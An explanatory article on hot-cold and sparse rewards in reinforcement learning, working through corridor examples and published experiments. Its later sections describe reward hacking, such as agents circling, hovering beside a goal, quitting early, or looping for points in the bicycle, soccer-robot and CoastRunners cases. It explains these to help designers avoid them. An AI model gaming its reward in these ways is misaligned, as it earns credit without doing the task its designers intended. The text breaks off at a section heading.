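# Hot-cold reward shaping and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning

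## Sparse goal rewards and hot-cold rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer decides how to compute it. For many tasks, the obvious choice is to reward only success. For example, a robot arm gets 1 when it touches its target and 0 the rest of the time. This kind of reward is called *sparse*. It matches the task exactly, but an agent that has never succeeded has seen only zeros and has nothing to learn from.

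A common remedy is to add a small reward for each step that brings the agent closer to the goal and an equal penalty for each step that takes it further away. This is called a *hot-cold reward*, after the children's game in which players call out "warmer" or "colder" to someone hunting for a hidden object. It is one kind of *shaping reward*, an extra reward whose only purpose is to guide learning. The *task reward* is the reward for doing what the designer wants, before any shaping rewards are added.

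### A corridor of eleven cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10, and its goal is to reach cell 10. The agent's *state* is the cell it is in. In every state it has three *actions*: step left, step right or stay put. Stepping left from cell 0 has no effect because there is a wall. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step right" or "pick at random". An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Over many training episodes, a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the actions that led to more reward.

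"More reward" needs a precise meaning, because an action can pay off much later. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how designers build rewards, give the standard one. The agent should maximise its expected *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards weighted down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9.

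Suppose the reward in the corridor is 1 for entering cell 10 and 0 for everything else. An agent that always steps right enters the goal with its tenth action, so its return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. An agent that waits five steps before setting off gets 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Discounting alone therefore gives a higher return for reaching the goal sooner, even though the reward itself does not depend on speed.

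Many learning algorithms estimate the value function, the Q-function or both from experience. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a fixed policy. For "always step right" it is 1 in cell 9, 0.9 in cell 8, about 0.66 in cell 5 and 0.39 in cell 0. The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a particular action once in a state and then following the policy. In cell 5 it is 0.66 for a step right, 0.59 for staying put and 0.53 for a step left. An agent that knew this Q-function could act perfectly by picking the action with the largest value in each cell. Under the sparse reward, though, until an agent reaches cell 10, its experience gives all three actions the same estimate, zero.

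### The sparse reward and three rewards built from distance

Yu and colleagues write the sparse reward as 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 if not. A similar version gives the agent a constant negative reward, say −1, for every step until it reaches the goal. This also counts as sparse, because the reward is the same in every cell and for every action and so doesn't indicate which way to go.

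Distance carries that information. In the corridor, let d be the agent's distance from the goal in cells, so d is 10 at the start and 0 at the goal. Designers base at least three rewards on d, and the usual names do not distinguish them.

The hot-cold reward is the old distance minus the new distance. The *one-sided hot-cold reward* is the same difference with negative values set to zero, so it rewards steps closer and gives zero for steps away. The *distance-level reward* is minus the new distance. It depends only on where the agent is now, not on whether it moved to get there.

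| Reward | Step closer (cell 5 to 6) | Step away (cell 5 to 4) | Standing still in cell 5 | Step into the goal (cell 9 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Hot-cold | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| One-sided hot-cold | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Distance-level | −4 | −6 | −5 | 0 |

The three distance rows show the distance reward alone. Designers usually add it to the sparse reward, which raises the last column by 1 in each of those rows.

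The rewards look similar for a single step toward the goal but differ over a whole episode. The totals here ignore discounting. Under the hot-cold reward, any route from cell 0 to cell 10 earns exactly 10, because every step back cancels a step forward. Under the one-sided version, steps back cancel nothing, so an agent that moves back and forth between cells 5 and 6 collects +1 on every second step for as long as the episode lasts. In a well-known case, an agent riding a simulated bicycle exploited this loophole by learning to ride in circles. Under the distance-level reward, the straight walk totals -45, and each extra step spent in cell 5 adds another -5. Some designers instead give a positive reward for being near the goal, so an agent earns more by lingering nearby.

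With discounting restored, the hot-cold rewards no longer cancel exactly. A small correction to the formula fixes this and gives potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

The relative size of the two rewards also matters. For an agent that walks straight to the goal with γ = 0.9, the hot-cold rewards add up to about 6.5 and the sparse reward contributes 0.39, so nearly all of the agent's return comes from the hot-cold rewards. A designer who wants a different balance can multiply the hot-cold reward by a small constant. Most published versions do something similar or make the reward for success large.

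The names for these rewards are used inconsistently, so readers can reliably tell which reward is meant only from its formula. Yu and colleagues call the usual replacement for a sparse goal reward distance-based, meaning minus the distance to the goal. CodeSignal's *Reward Shaping for Faster Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, a commercial programming course, also teaches a "distance-based approach", but uses the phrase for a small reward for moving closer and a small penalty for moving away. The terms "dense reward" and "progress reward" are no more reliable.

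Some reward formulas combine several of these rewards. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point while steering around two pillars. The reward includes a distance-level term (minus the distance in metres), a one-sided hot-cold term, a bonus of 5 for arrival and a penalty of 0.05 per step. Hao made the hot-cold term one-sided because the pillars block the straight line to every goal, and a two-sided term would add a further penalty whenever the necessary detour led away from the goal. The step penalty also removes the incentive to move back and forth in this case, since a swing of 5 cm out and back earns 0.05 and loses 0.10. At the pillar size used in training, the arm reached its goal safely in 94.3% of trials with the one-sided term and 93.7% without it. The distance-level term was present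 both times, so the comparison shows only that the second distance reward added little to the first.

### The "Warmer-Colder" reward

One paper, *FindView* (Ishikawa and Aoki, 2022), does name its reward after the game. Its agent must find a particular view inside a 360° photograph by turning a virtual camera. At each step, the agent sees the target picture and its own current picture, and either turns the camera one degree up, down, left or right, or declares that it has finished. There are about 43,560 possible views, and the episode ends after 5,000 steps if the agent has not stopped by then. An agent acting at random will rarely reach the exact view, let alone stop there, so a reward given only for perfect success would be very sparse.

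Their Warmer-Colder reward for step t is

0.1 × (distance from the target at step t−1 − distance from the target at step t)

where the distance is the error in the camera's vertical angle plus the error in its horizontal angle, in degrees. This is the hot-cold reward from the corridor, multiplied by 0.1. Since each turn normally changes one of the two angles by one degree, a turn toward the target earns 0.1 and a turn away loses 0.1.

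The reward has two more terms. The first subtracts 0.01 at every step, so a good turn gives +0.09 and a bad one −0.11. The second is a success reward of 100 / (remaining error + 10), given when the agent stops. A perfect stop therefore gives 10, a stop ten degrees off gives 5, and a stop ninety degrees off gives 1. An agent that never stops receives a penalty of 100. Ishikawa and Aoki chose this graded form after finding that large rewards for exact success made training unstable. Their task reward is therefore sparse in time, because it stays at zero until the end, but less strict about the goal than the corridor's.

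For a target 60 degrees to the side and 20 degrees up, the shortest route takes 80 turns. Without discounting, the hot-cold rewards for those turns total 7.2 and the perfect stop adds 10, so the hot-cold and success rewards are of comparable size in this case.

The trained agent stopped in every episode on the easy indoor scenes, and 97.6% of those stops were on exactly the right view. It is hard to say how much the Warmer-Colder term contributed to this result, because the main benchmarks compare the agent with hand-written image-matching programs rather than with an agent trained without the term.

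### Where the formula comes from, and where it went

Ishikawa and Aoki credit the idea to *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), which presents a simulator where virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. In the test task, the robot is given a set of coordinates and has 500 actions to stop within 0.2 metres of them and signal that it has arrived. The reward at each step, which Savva and colleagues gave no special name, is the old distance to the goal minus the new distance, minus a time penalty of 0.01, with 10 added on success.

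The robot moves forward 0.25 metres at a time, so an unobstructed step along the shortest route earns a net reward of +0.24. A turn on the spot doesn't change the distance and earns −0.01. Starting distances range from 1 to 30 metres, and the hot-cold part of the reward adds up to roughly the distance covered. The success reward is therefore much larger than the hot-cold part on short trips, but only about a third as large on the longest ones. Distance is measured along the shortest walkable path, not in a straight line through walls. The simulator needs a map of the building to compute this distance, but the robot doesn't need one, and the reward doesn't have to be computed after training.

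Later navigation work reused the formula with small changes. *GridToPix* (2021) is typical in keeping the difference in path length, which it calls a progress reward, and it also defines a "terminal" alternative without the progress term. For a different task, in which agents move a piece of furniture, it uses a one-sided version that gives a reward only when the furniture gets closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the episode. In the corridor, this version would give an agent shuttling between cells 5 and 6 a reward of +1 the first time it entered cell 6 and nothing after that. This closes the loophole but makes the reward depend on the history of the episode as well as the current move.

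*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) reuses the Habitat reward with a success bonus of 2.5 and reports that the agent fails completely without the distance term. *Think before Go* (2026) repeats the formula for robots that must find the place where a photograph was taken, and adds a similar term for turning toward the right view once the robot is within a metre. It criticizes the distance term because a robot in a confusing corridor can start making short back-and-forth movements, and its net progress is then small and noisy.

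In the computer animation paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control*, Souza and Velho (2020) trained a virtual dog to fetch objects. They rewarded it at each moment in proportion to its speed in the direction of the target, so the reward was positive when the dog ran toward the object and negative when it ran away. This is a hot-cold reward for continuous movement, because speed toward a target is the rate at which the distance shrinks. They also trained the dog with a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the object.

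### Shaping, from pigeons to robots

Souza and Velho compare giving rewards to teaching a pet a trick, and the word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for a way of teaching behaviour that an animal would almost never produce unprompted. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the trainer first feeds it for turning slightly toward the spot, then only for moving toward it, then only for positions closer and closer to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak.

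In Skinner's procedure, the trainer keeps raising the standard, so behaviour that earned food one day may earn nothing the next, whereas a hot-cold reward follows the same formula throughout training. Reinforcement learning researchers have used "shaping" for both ideas. Starting with easy versions of a task and moving to harder ones is now usually called curriculum learning, and "reward shaping" means the extra reward. Ishikawa and Aoki used reward shaping and also moved their camera agent from easy starting views to hard ones as training went on.

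Robotics researchers began using the term "shaping" in the 1990s. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used a training program that rewarded a robot's moves much as an animal trainer would, and they called this approach "robot shaping". In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) proposed "progress estimators", which reward a robot for measurable progress toward its current goal, and tested them on mobile robots learning to forage. These robots faced the same problem as in the corridor example, made worse by noisy sensors and by other robots getting in the way.

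No single paper introduced the hot-cold reward. The label is informal, the formula is simple enough for people to reinvent, and most people who use it give it another name or none. The evidence about it is therefore scattered across work on navigation, robot arms, games and, more recently, language models.

A designer deciding whether to add a hot-cold reward to a sparse one needs to know how much sooner, if at all, the agent will learn to reach the goal. The designer also needs to know what the agent will do after training, because it will have learned to maximise the sum of both rewards, and only the sparse reward represents the task.

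## Why hot-cold rewards speed up learning

A sparse reward delays learning in two ways. The agent must first reach the goal by luck. The learning algorithm must then work out which earlier actions led to the reward, and common algorithms do this slowly. A hot-cold reward shortens both delays, and the corridor is simple enough that we can calculate by how much. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent here must move left or right at every step, and its episodes have no time limit.

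### Finding the goal by chance

An untrained agent picks left or right with equal probability, so it wanders at random. Let eₖ be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell k to cell k+1 for the first time. In cell 0, half of its moves go right and the other half bump into the wall, so e₀ = 2. In any later cell, the agent takes one step, and half the time that step goes right. The other half of the time it lands in cell k−1, so it must first get back to cell k and then try again:

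eₖ = 1 + ½(eₖ₋₁ + eₖ), which rearranges to eₖ = eₖ₋₁ + 2

The averages are therefore 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to 20 for the move from cell 9 to cell 10. If the goal is N cells from the start, the whole trip takes 2 + 4 + … + 2N = N(N+1) steps on average. That is 110 steps for 10 cells and 10,100 for 100 cells, so a corridor ten times as long takes about ninety times as long to cross. If episodes also end after 1,000 steps, a random agent would reach the end of the 100-cell corridor in only about one episode in 300.

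The corridor is a mild case, because a wrong step sets the agent back only one cell. If every step left sent the agent back to cell 0, it would need ten steps right in a row, which would take a random agent 2,046 steps on average (2¹¹ − 2). With 100 cells, it would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps.

In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) report that previous work had concluded that learning to reach a goal from scratch often takes exponential time. They showed that much of the problem comes from how the designer sets up the task. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the Q-function, is slow when all its estimates start at zero and the only reward is at the goal. In deterministic domains, where an action always has the same effect, penalising every action or changing the starting estimates is enough to remove the exponential growth.

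A step penalty helps by changing how the agent explores. Each time the agent tries an action, its estimate for that action falls below zero, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore keeps moving on to actions it has not tried. In *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2000) call this set-up the action-penalty representation, and they call a reward given only at the goal the goal-reward representation. Both are sparse rewards.

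A step penalty alone may provide part of the speed-up seen with hot-cold rewards. The Habitat and FindView rewards contain both a distance term and a step penalty, so comparing either reward with a plain 1-or-0 reward would not isolate the effect of the distance term.

### Spreading the reward backward

The agent learns little from its first success. After each action, one-step Q-learning updates one estimate, moving it toward the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. When the agent first enters cell 10, only the estimate for stepping right from cell 9 rises. The algorithm had already updated the estimates for the earlier steps, before the agent had received any reward.

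In the next episode the agent wanders until it reaches cell 9. The step from cell 8 to cell 9 now leads to a state with a positive estimate, so the estimate for stepping right from cell 8 rises too. From cell 9 the agent walks straight into the goal, which ends the episode. Each success extends the known part of the route by one cell, so the known part reaches cell 0 after ten successes.

The random-walk formula gives the total number of steps needed for learning. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate, and chooses at random when the estimates are equal, takes 110 steps on average in its first episode. Its second episode takes an average of 90 random steps to reach cell 9 and one more to finish, its third takes 72 random steps and two more, and so on. After ten episodes and an average of 485 steps in total, the agent chooses correctly in every cell. In the 100-cell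 corridor, it needs 100 episodes and an average of about 348,000 steps.

Grześ and Kudenko say this backward spread is slow because it is iterative, and they give that as a reason for using reward shaping. Some algorithms also shorten this second delay by carrying a reward back over many steps at once, or by replaying a successful episode in reverse order. They don't help the agent find the goal for the first time, because until then there is no reward to carry back.

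### Learning from every step

With the hot-cold reward, the agent can tell from a single step whether an action was good, since a step right earns +1 and a step left earns −1 (or 0 at the wall). Once it has tried both actions in each of the ten cells outside the goal, 20 tries in total, it can choose correctly everywhere by comparing immediate rewards. It could do so even with γ = 0, which gives future rewards no weight.

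The Q-learning agent does not have to try every action. When it enters a new cell, it steps right half the time and moves on. The other half, it steps left, gets a penalty, walks back and then steps right, which takes three steps. It therefore takes an average of two steps per cell. At the wall in cell 0, it also makes an average of two random choices before it moves on. With γ = 0.9, the agent reaches the goal after an average of 20 steps in its first episode, and from then on it always steps right.

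| Average steps of experience | Sparse reward | Hot-cold reward |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival, 10 cells | 110 | 20 |
| Correct choice in every cell, 10 cells | 485 | 20 |
| First arrival, 100 cells | 10,100 | 200 |
| Correct choice in every cell, 100 cells | about 348,000 | 200 |

The hot-cold agent's advantage grows with the length of the corridor, because its total training time rises in proportion to the length, while the sparse agent's rises with roughly the cube of the length. The corridor is close to the best possible case for a distance reward, since moves never fail and getting closer to the goal is always right. If the distance measure led into a dead end, the agent would learn the wrong moves just as quickly.

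### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003) formalized this intuition in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. A task has a *reward horizon* of H if looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best next action in every state that the best policy visits. The definition allows a small chance of error. It also requires that the returns not be too noisy compared with the gap between the best course of action and its competitors, so that the agent can tell them apart with a reasonable amount of experience.

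In the corridor, the sparse reward has a horizon of 10, because an agent in cell 0 that looks only nine steps ahead sees no reward, no matter what it does. The hot-cold reward has a horizon of 1.

Laud and DeJong then analysed a simple learning algorithm. In each unfamiliar state, it tries every plan of H steps many times, fixes the first action of the best plan, and moves on to the next state. From cell 0 with H = 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, one of which reaches the goal. With H = 1, there are two plans. They proved that the number of episodes the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the horizon and depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states, which is often far larger. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the horizon, that episodes have a maximum length, and that they all start from the same state, though Laud and DeJong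 say the results extend easily to several starting states.

Hardly anyone trains agents with this algorithm, so Laud and DeJong also ran an experiment with ordinary Q-learning. A simulated two-legged machine learned to walk as far as possible in episodes of about 30 actions. They took the best shaping reward from their earlier work on the same machine and varied only how often the agent received it. One group got it after every action, others got the average over the last 5 or 15 actions as a single reward, and a final group got no shaping reward.

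| Shaping reward | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs. The results are good evidence that delay itself slows learning, because the three shaped groups received rewards from the same formula. Averaging rewards across actions also hides which action was good, but delay has this effect in any task. The fivefold gap between the first and last groups is less informative about shaping in general, because Laud and DeJong deliberately chose a shaping reward they knew worked well.

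Discounting gives another reason why a short horizon helps. In the 100-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the sparse reward makes stepping right from cell 0 worth about 0.00003. Stepping left wastes one step and is worth 10% less, a difference of about 0.000003, which even slight noise would hide. Under the hot-cold reward, the difference is about 1. Raising γ to 0.99 would increase the sparse-reward difference to about 0.004, but the agent would still have to find the goal first.

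Laud's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), defines the "opportunity value" of an action as how much more the agent can still earn from its new state than from its old one. Adding this quantity to the task reward always gives a horizon of 1, the shortest possible, and does not change which policy is best. But computing it exactly requires knowing the values that the agent is trying to learn. A hot-cold reward can be seen as an easily computed substitute that uses distance in place of value, and it works to the extent that the two agree.

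### Ruling out parts of the state space

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes *sample complexity*, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn, in terms of how much of the environment it has to explore. In one example, the agent is in the middle of a maze and the goal is somewhere on one side. Without guidance, the agent has to explore both halves, but a rough idea of where the goal is lets it rule out one half early.

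In their set-up, the designer supplies a guess Ṽ of the best achievable return from each state, along with a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the guess. A β close to 1 means an accurate guess. The algorithm gives the agent smaller bonuses for exploring states where the guess is low, and it caps its value estimates at βṼ. If an action looks worse than the best alternative even when its value is estimated as high as the guess allows, the agent soon stops taking it, and so stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions.

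Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total return that the agent loses during training by not yet acting optimally. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a second term that grows only slowly with training, their upper limit on regret after T episodes is proportional to

H × β × Ṽmax × √(remaining states × actions × T)

Here H is the episode length, Ṽmax is the largest guess, and the remaining states are those the guess could not rule out. If a guess rules out half of the states, this formula requires half as many episodes for a given average loss per episode.

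The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the same state cannot occur at two different times within an episode. It also assumes that the algorithm knows the reward function in advance. Most importantly, the algorithm does not add the shaping to the reward. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a standard algorithm run with a hot-cold term added to the reward, though the explanation of where the savings come from may still apply.

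Gupta and colleagues ran simulations comparing the algorithm with an unshaped version in an open grid, in a single corridor with the goal at the far end, and in a double corridor with the agent in the middle and the goal on one side. The shaped version learned faster overall, but shaping helped much less in the single corridor than in the double one.

The hot-cold reward saved so many steps in the corridor calculation above because the agent it was compared with wandered at random. The unshaped algorithm here, by contrast, already gives itself bonuses for visiting new states, so in a single corridor it keeps heading for unseen cells and soon reaches the goal. How much a hot-cold reward helps therefore depends on how badly the agent would explore without it. Random wandering is still a fair comparison for much practical work because, as Gupta and colleagues note, many practitioners shape the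 reward and use no dedicated exploration method.

The quality of the guess also affected how fast the agent learned. Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by randomly distorting the true values. Even fairly large distortions did little harm in the open grid, but in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, bad guesses along those paths slowed learning considerably. Real designers don't have the true values, so their guesses could be wrong in more systematic ways than these random distortions.

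### Measured speed-ups

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) ran the classic experiment in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, where they also proved which shaping rewards leave the best policies unchanged. Klassen (2016) describes the setup in course slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move north, south, east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. Every step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

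Ng and colleagues used the potential

Φ = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal plus vertical moves between two cells. They divided by 0.8 because an attempt to move toward the goal gains about 0.8 cells on average, so Φ estimates the total cost of the remaining trip. With γ = 1, the resulting shaping reward is the ordinary hot-cold reward multiplied by 1.25. They tested it at full strength, at half strength and not at all.

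Away from the edges of the grid, an attempt to move toward the goal ends up closer 90% of the time and further away 10% of the time. Adding the step cost gives these average immediate rewards:

| Shaping | Trying to move toward the goal | Trying to move away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half strength | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Full strength | 0 | −2 |

In the published learning curves, the agent with full-strength shaping learned fastest, followed by the agent with half-strength shaping and then the unshaped agent. The unshaped agent already had a step penalty, so this experiment separates the effect of distance from that of the penalty.

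In a second test, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal would be a poor guide, since the next flag may lie in the other direction. Ng and colleagues based the potential on the number of flags collected, so the agent got a shaping reward only when it picked one up. This still sped up learning, and a more finely tuned potential helped more. In Laud and DeJong's terms, rewarding each flag cut the horizon from the whole trip to the distance between one flag and the next.

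Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the first delay in the video game Pong. The agent scores a point by hitting the ball past the computer opponent's paddle. A shot from the middle of the agent's paddle is flat and easy to return, so the agent has to hit the ball with one of the two edges, each three pixels high. Delfosse and colleagues estimated that a random agent manages a winning shot in about 3% of attempts, or once in 33. At about 60 steps per attempt, that is around 2,000 steps, and a random agent took 2,230 in their experiment.

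They then added a reward that was larger the closer the paddle was to the ball vertically. At the start of training, an agent with this reward made a winning shot about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as without it. A paddle that stays near the ball hits it more often and so gets more chances at a lucky edge shot. But this is a distance-level reward, not a hot-cold one, and the count measures only how often an early agent scores by chance, not how much sooner it learned to play well.

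The same paper illustrates the second delay with the Atari game Skiing. The agent is rewarded for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which turns earned the reward. Agents that also received rewards for speed and for progress toward the flags reached human-level scores, while agents without these extra rewards did worse than random play. Delfosse and colleagues also removed irrelevant information from the input of the agents with extra rewards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the progress reward alone.

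Much of the evidence on whether hot-cold rewards speed up learning comes from grid worlds and simple games. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of shaping for robots, notes that most such tests of potential-based rewards have used grid worlds and other systems with few dimensions.

### When the reward is the wrong size

A hot-cold reward that points in the right direction can still be too small or too large. If it is too small, the agent struggles to distinguish it from noise. In Laud and DeJong's analysis, the number of tries needed to tell two options apart grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the gap between them. If the noise comes from the task reward, making the hot-cold reward 100 times smaller shrinks the gap it creates by the same factor, so the agent needs about 10,000 times as many tries to detect it.

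It is less obvious why an overly large reward causes trouble, but the grid world helps explain it. On a 10 × 10 grid, the two corners are 18 moves apart, and the best possible return from the start is about −22.5. Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential from each state's value. At full strength, the potential at the start is also −22.5, so the remaining value is about 0. An agent whose estimates all start at zero is then almost right about good moves and mainly has to learn which moves are bad. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting the estimates at the potential.

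With half-strength shaping, the correct value at the start is about −11, so an estimate of zero is too high by about 11. Without shaping, it is too high by 22.5. With double-strength shaping, the correct value is +22.5, so an estimate of zero is too low by the same amount that it was too high without shaping.

Optimistic estimates slow learning, because the agent tries each alternative and finds it worse than estimated, but they push it to explore. Pessimistic estimates discourage exploration. The first moves that bring the agent closer to the goal earn a positive reward and look better than anything it has not tried, so it tends to repeat them. This does little harm in an open grid, where most routes toward the goal are equally short. But if the shortest route begins by moving away from the goal, the agent may take a long time to discover it.

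## Why agents circle, hover or quit early under distance rewards

A distance reward can make learning faster and still teach the wrong behaviour. If moving back and forth in front of the goal earns more than reaching it, an agent that learns perfectly will never reach it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent's behaviour earns a high reward but does badly on the intended task. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) consider the term unfair to the agent, because it has correctly maximised a flawed reward.

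In the corridor, the agent can again step left, step right or stay put. The episode has no time limit, and γ is 0.95. Entering cell 10 pays a goal reward G on top of the distance reward and ends the episode. If G is below a certain threshold, the best policy is to avoid the goal. The threshold depends on the kind of distance reward.

### Circling

Under the one-sided hot-cold reward, an agent in cell 9 can step into the goal, which pays 1 + G. It can also step back to cell 8 for nothing, return to cell 9 for a reward of 1, and repeat this forever. The return from going back and forth is

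γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²) = 0.95 / 0.0975 ≈ 9.7

The agent should therefore enter the goal only if 1 + G is more than 9.7, so G must be more than about 8.7. Making a few laps first doesn't change the threshold, because after each lap the agent is back in cell 9 with the same choice, and if one lap is worthwhile, the next one is too.

When G is below 8.7, an agent following the best policy walks straight from cell 0 to cell 9, because each step right earns a reward of 1, and then goes back and forth. Until it turns back at cell 9, it behaves exactly like an agent that has learned the task.

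Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use this reward as an example of a misaligned one. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps taken toward the goal, so the agent maximizes it by taking as many such steps as possible, and reaching the goal would stop it from taking more.

The ordinary hot-cold reward removes the incentive to circle, because a lap loses 1 on the way out and gains only 0.95, after discounting, on the way back. A large enough step penalty can also remove it. Subtracting 0.5 from the one-sided reward at every step gives +0.5 for a step closer and −0.5 for a step away, which is the hot-cold reward at half strength. A smaller penalty may not be enough. In an example from Klassen, every step gives −1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step back and one step forward together give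 −1 + 2 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats them for long enough will earn more than 100.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal, with no matching penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

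On a circle with a 50-metre radius, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. If the reward was proportional to progress, with no penalty for moving away, each lap earned credit for about 100 metres even though the bicycle ended up where it began.

The bicycle agent's behaviour does not fully match the corridor calculation. Riding straight at the goal earns credit on every metre, while circling earns it on only part of each lap, so the best policy would be to ride most of the way to the goal before circling. But this agent circled at the start. It may have settled on the first rewarding behaviour it could manage without falling over.

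### Touching the ball and hitting the targets

An agent can exploit any intermediate reward that it can collect repeatedly, whether or not the reward involves distance. *Shaping*, a set of course slides by Parr (2024), describes a soccer robot whose designers wanted it to score goals. They added a reward for getting the ball, since a robot can't score without it. The robot learned to "vibrate" next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score. Ng and colleagues (1999) also tell this story, and they trace some well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

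We can use the corridor formula to estimate roughly how large the reward for scoring would have to be. Suppose the robot can touch the ball on every second step, scoring ends the game, and γ is 0.99. Touching the ball forever is then worth 1 / (1 − γ²), or about 50, times the reward for one touch. The reward for scoring would have to be larger than that, even for a robot that could score immediately and without fail.

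OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

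The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, this was more than a boat could score by completing the course in the normal way. More training would therefore not have taught the agent to finish the race.

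The target points were already in the game OpenAI used, whereas the soccer designers added the ball reward to help the agent learn. But the points have the same effect as a badly chosen shaping reward, because the designer uses them as a proxy for progress and the agent can collect them without making any.

### Hovering

Some designers reward the agent for being near the goal. One such reward in the corridor is 1 − d/10, where d is the distance to the goal after the move. The agent receives 0.5 in cell 5, 0.9 in cell 9 and 1 at the goal.

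An agent that waits in cell 9 receives 0.9 on every step, and its return is

0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.95) = 18

Entering the goal gives a one-time reward of 1 + G, so the agent enters only if G is more than 17. Otherwise, the best policy is to walk to cell 9 and stand there.

This reward is higher at the goal than anywhere else, but arriving ends the episode, so the agent would give up an endless series of 0.9s for a single reward. If the episode continued after arrival, standing on the goal would give 1 per step and have a value of 20. The agent would then go in even with no goal reward.

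### Quitting early

Designers can prevent hovering by making the distance-level reward negative. Subtracting 1 from the hovering reward and multiplying the result by 10 gives −d, the distance-level reward from the first section. The agent then receives −1 for each step it waits beside the goal, so it does better by going in.

Knox explains that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes which policies are best. Adding or subtracting a constant from every reward is also harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. But when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts, adding a positive constant favours long episodes and subtracting one favours short episodes.

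The shortest episode may not be a successful one. Suppose the corridor has a pit to the left of cell 0 instead of a wall. Falling in ends the episode with a reward of 0. An agent that walks from cell 0 to the goal passes through distances 9, 8, 7 and so on, and the distance penalties add up to

9 + 8γ + 7γ² + … + γ⁸ ≈ 39.5

The goal reward comes with the tenth action, so its weight is γ⁹, or about 0.63. Walking to the goal beats jumping into the pit only if 0.63 × G is more than 39.5, so G must be more than about 63.

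A sparse reward with a step penalty can cause a milder form of the same problem. If the penalty is 1 per step at any distance, the discounted penalties for the walk total about 8.0, and the agent needs a goal reward of about 12.7 to make the walk worthwhile. The threshold is about five times as high under the distance-level reward because its penalties are largest at the start, when the agent is furthest from the goal.

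The failure also depends on where the agent starts. With no goal reward, the best policy is to head for the pit from cells 0, 1 and 2, and for the goal from cell 3 onward. A designer who tests the agent only from cells near the goal would see it succeed every time.

In a real task, the pit could be a fall, a crash or any other event that ends the episode. The obvious fix is to penalize the bad ending. In the corridor, the penalty for falling into the pit would have to exceed 39.5 to make the walk worthwhile without a goal reward.

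### Why designers write these rewards

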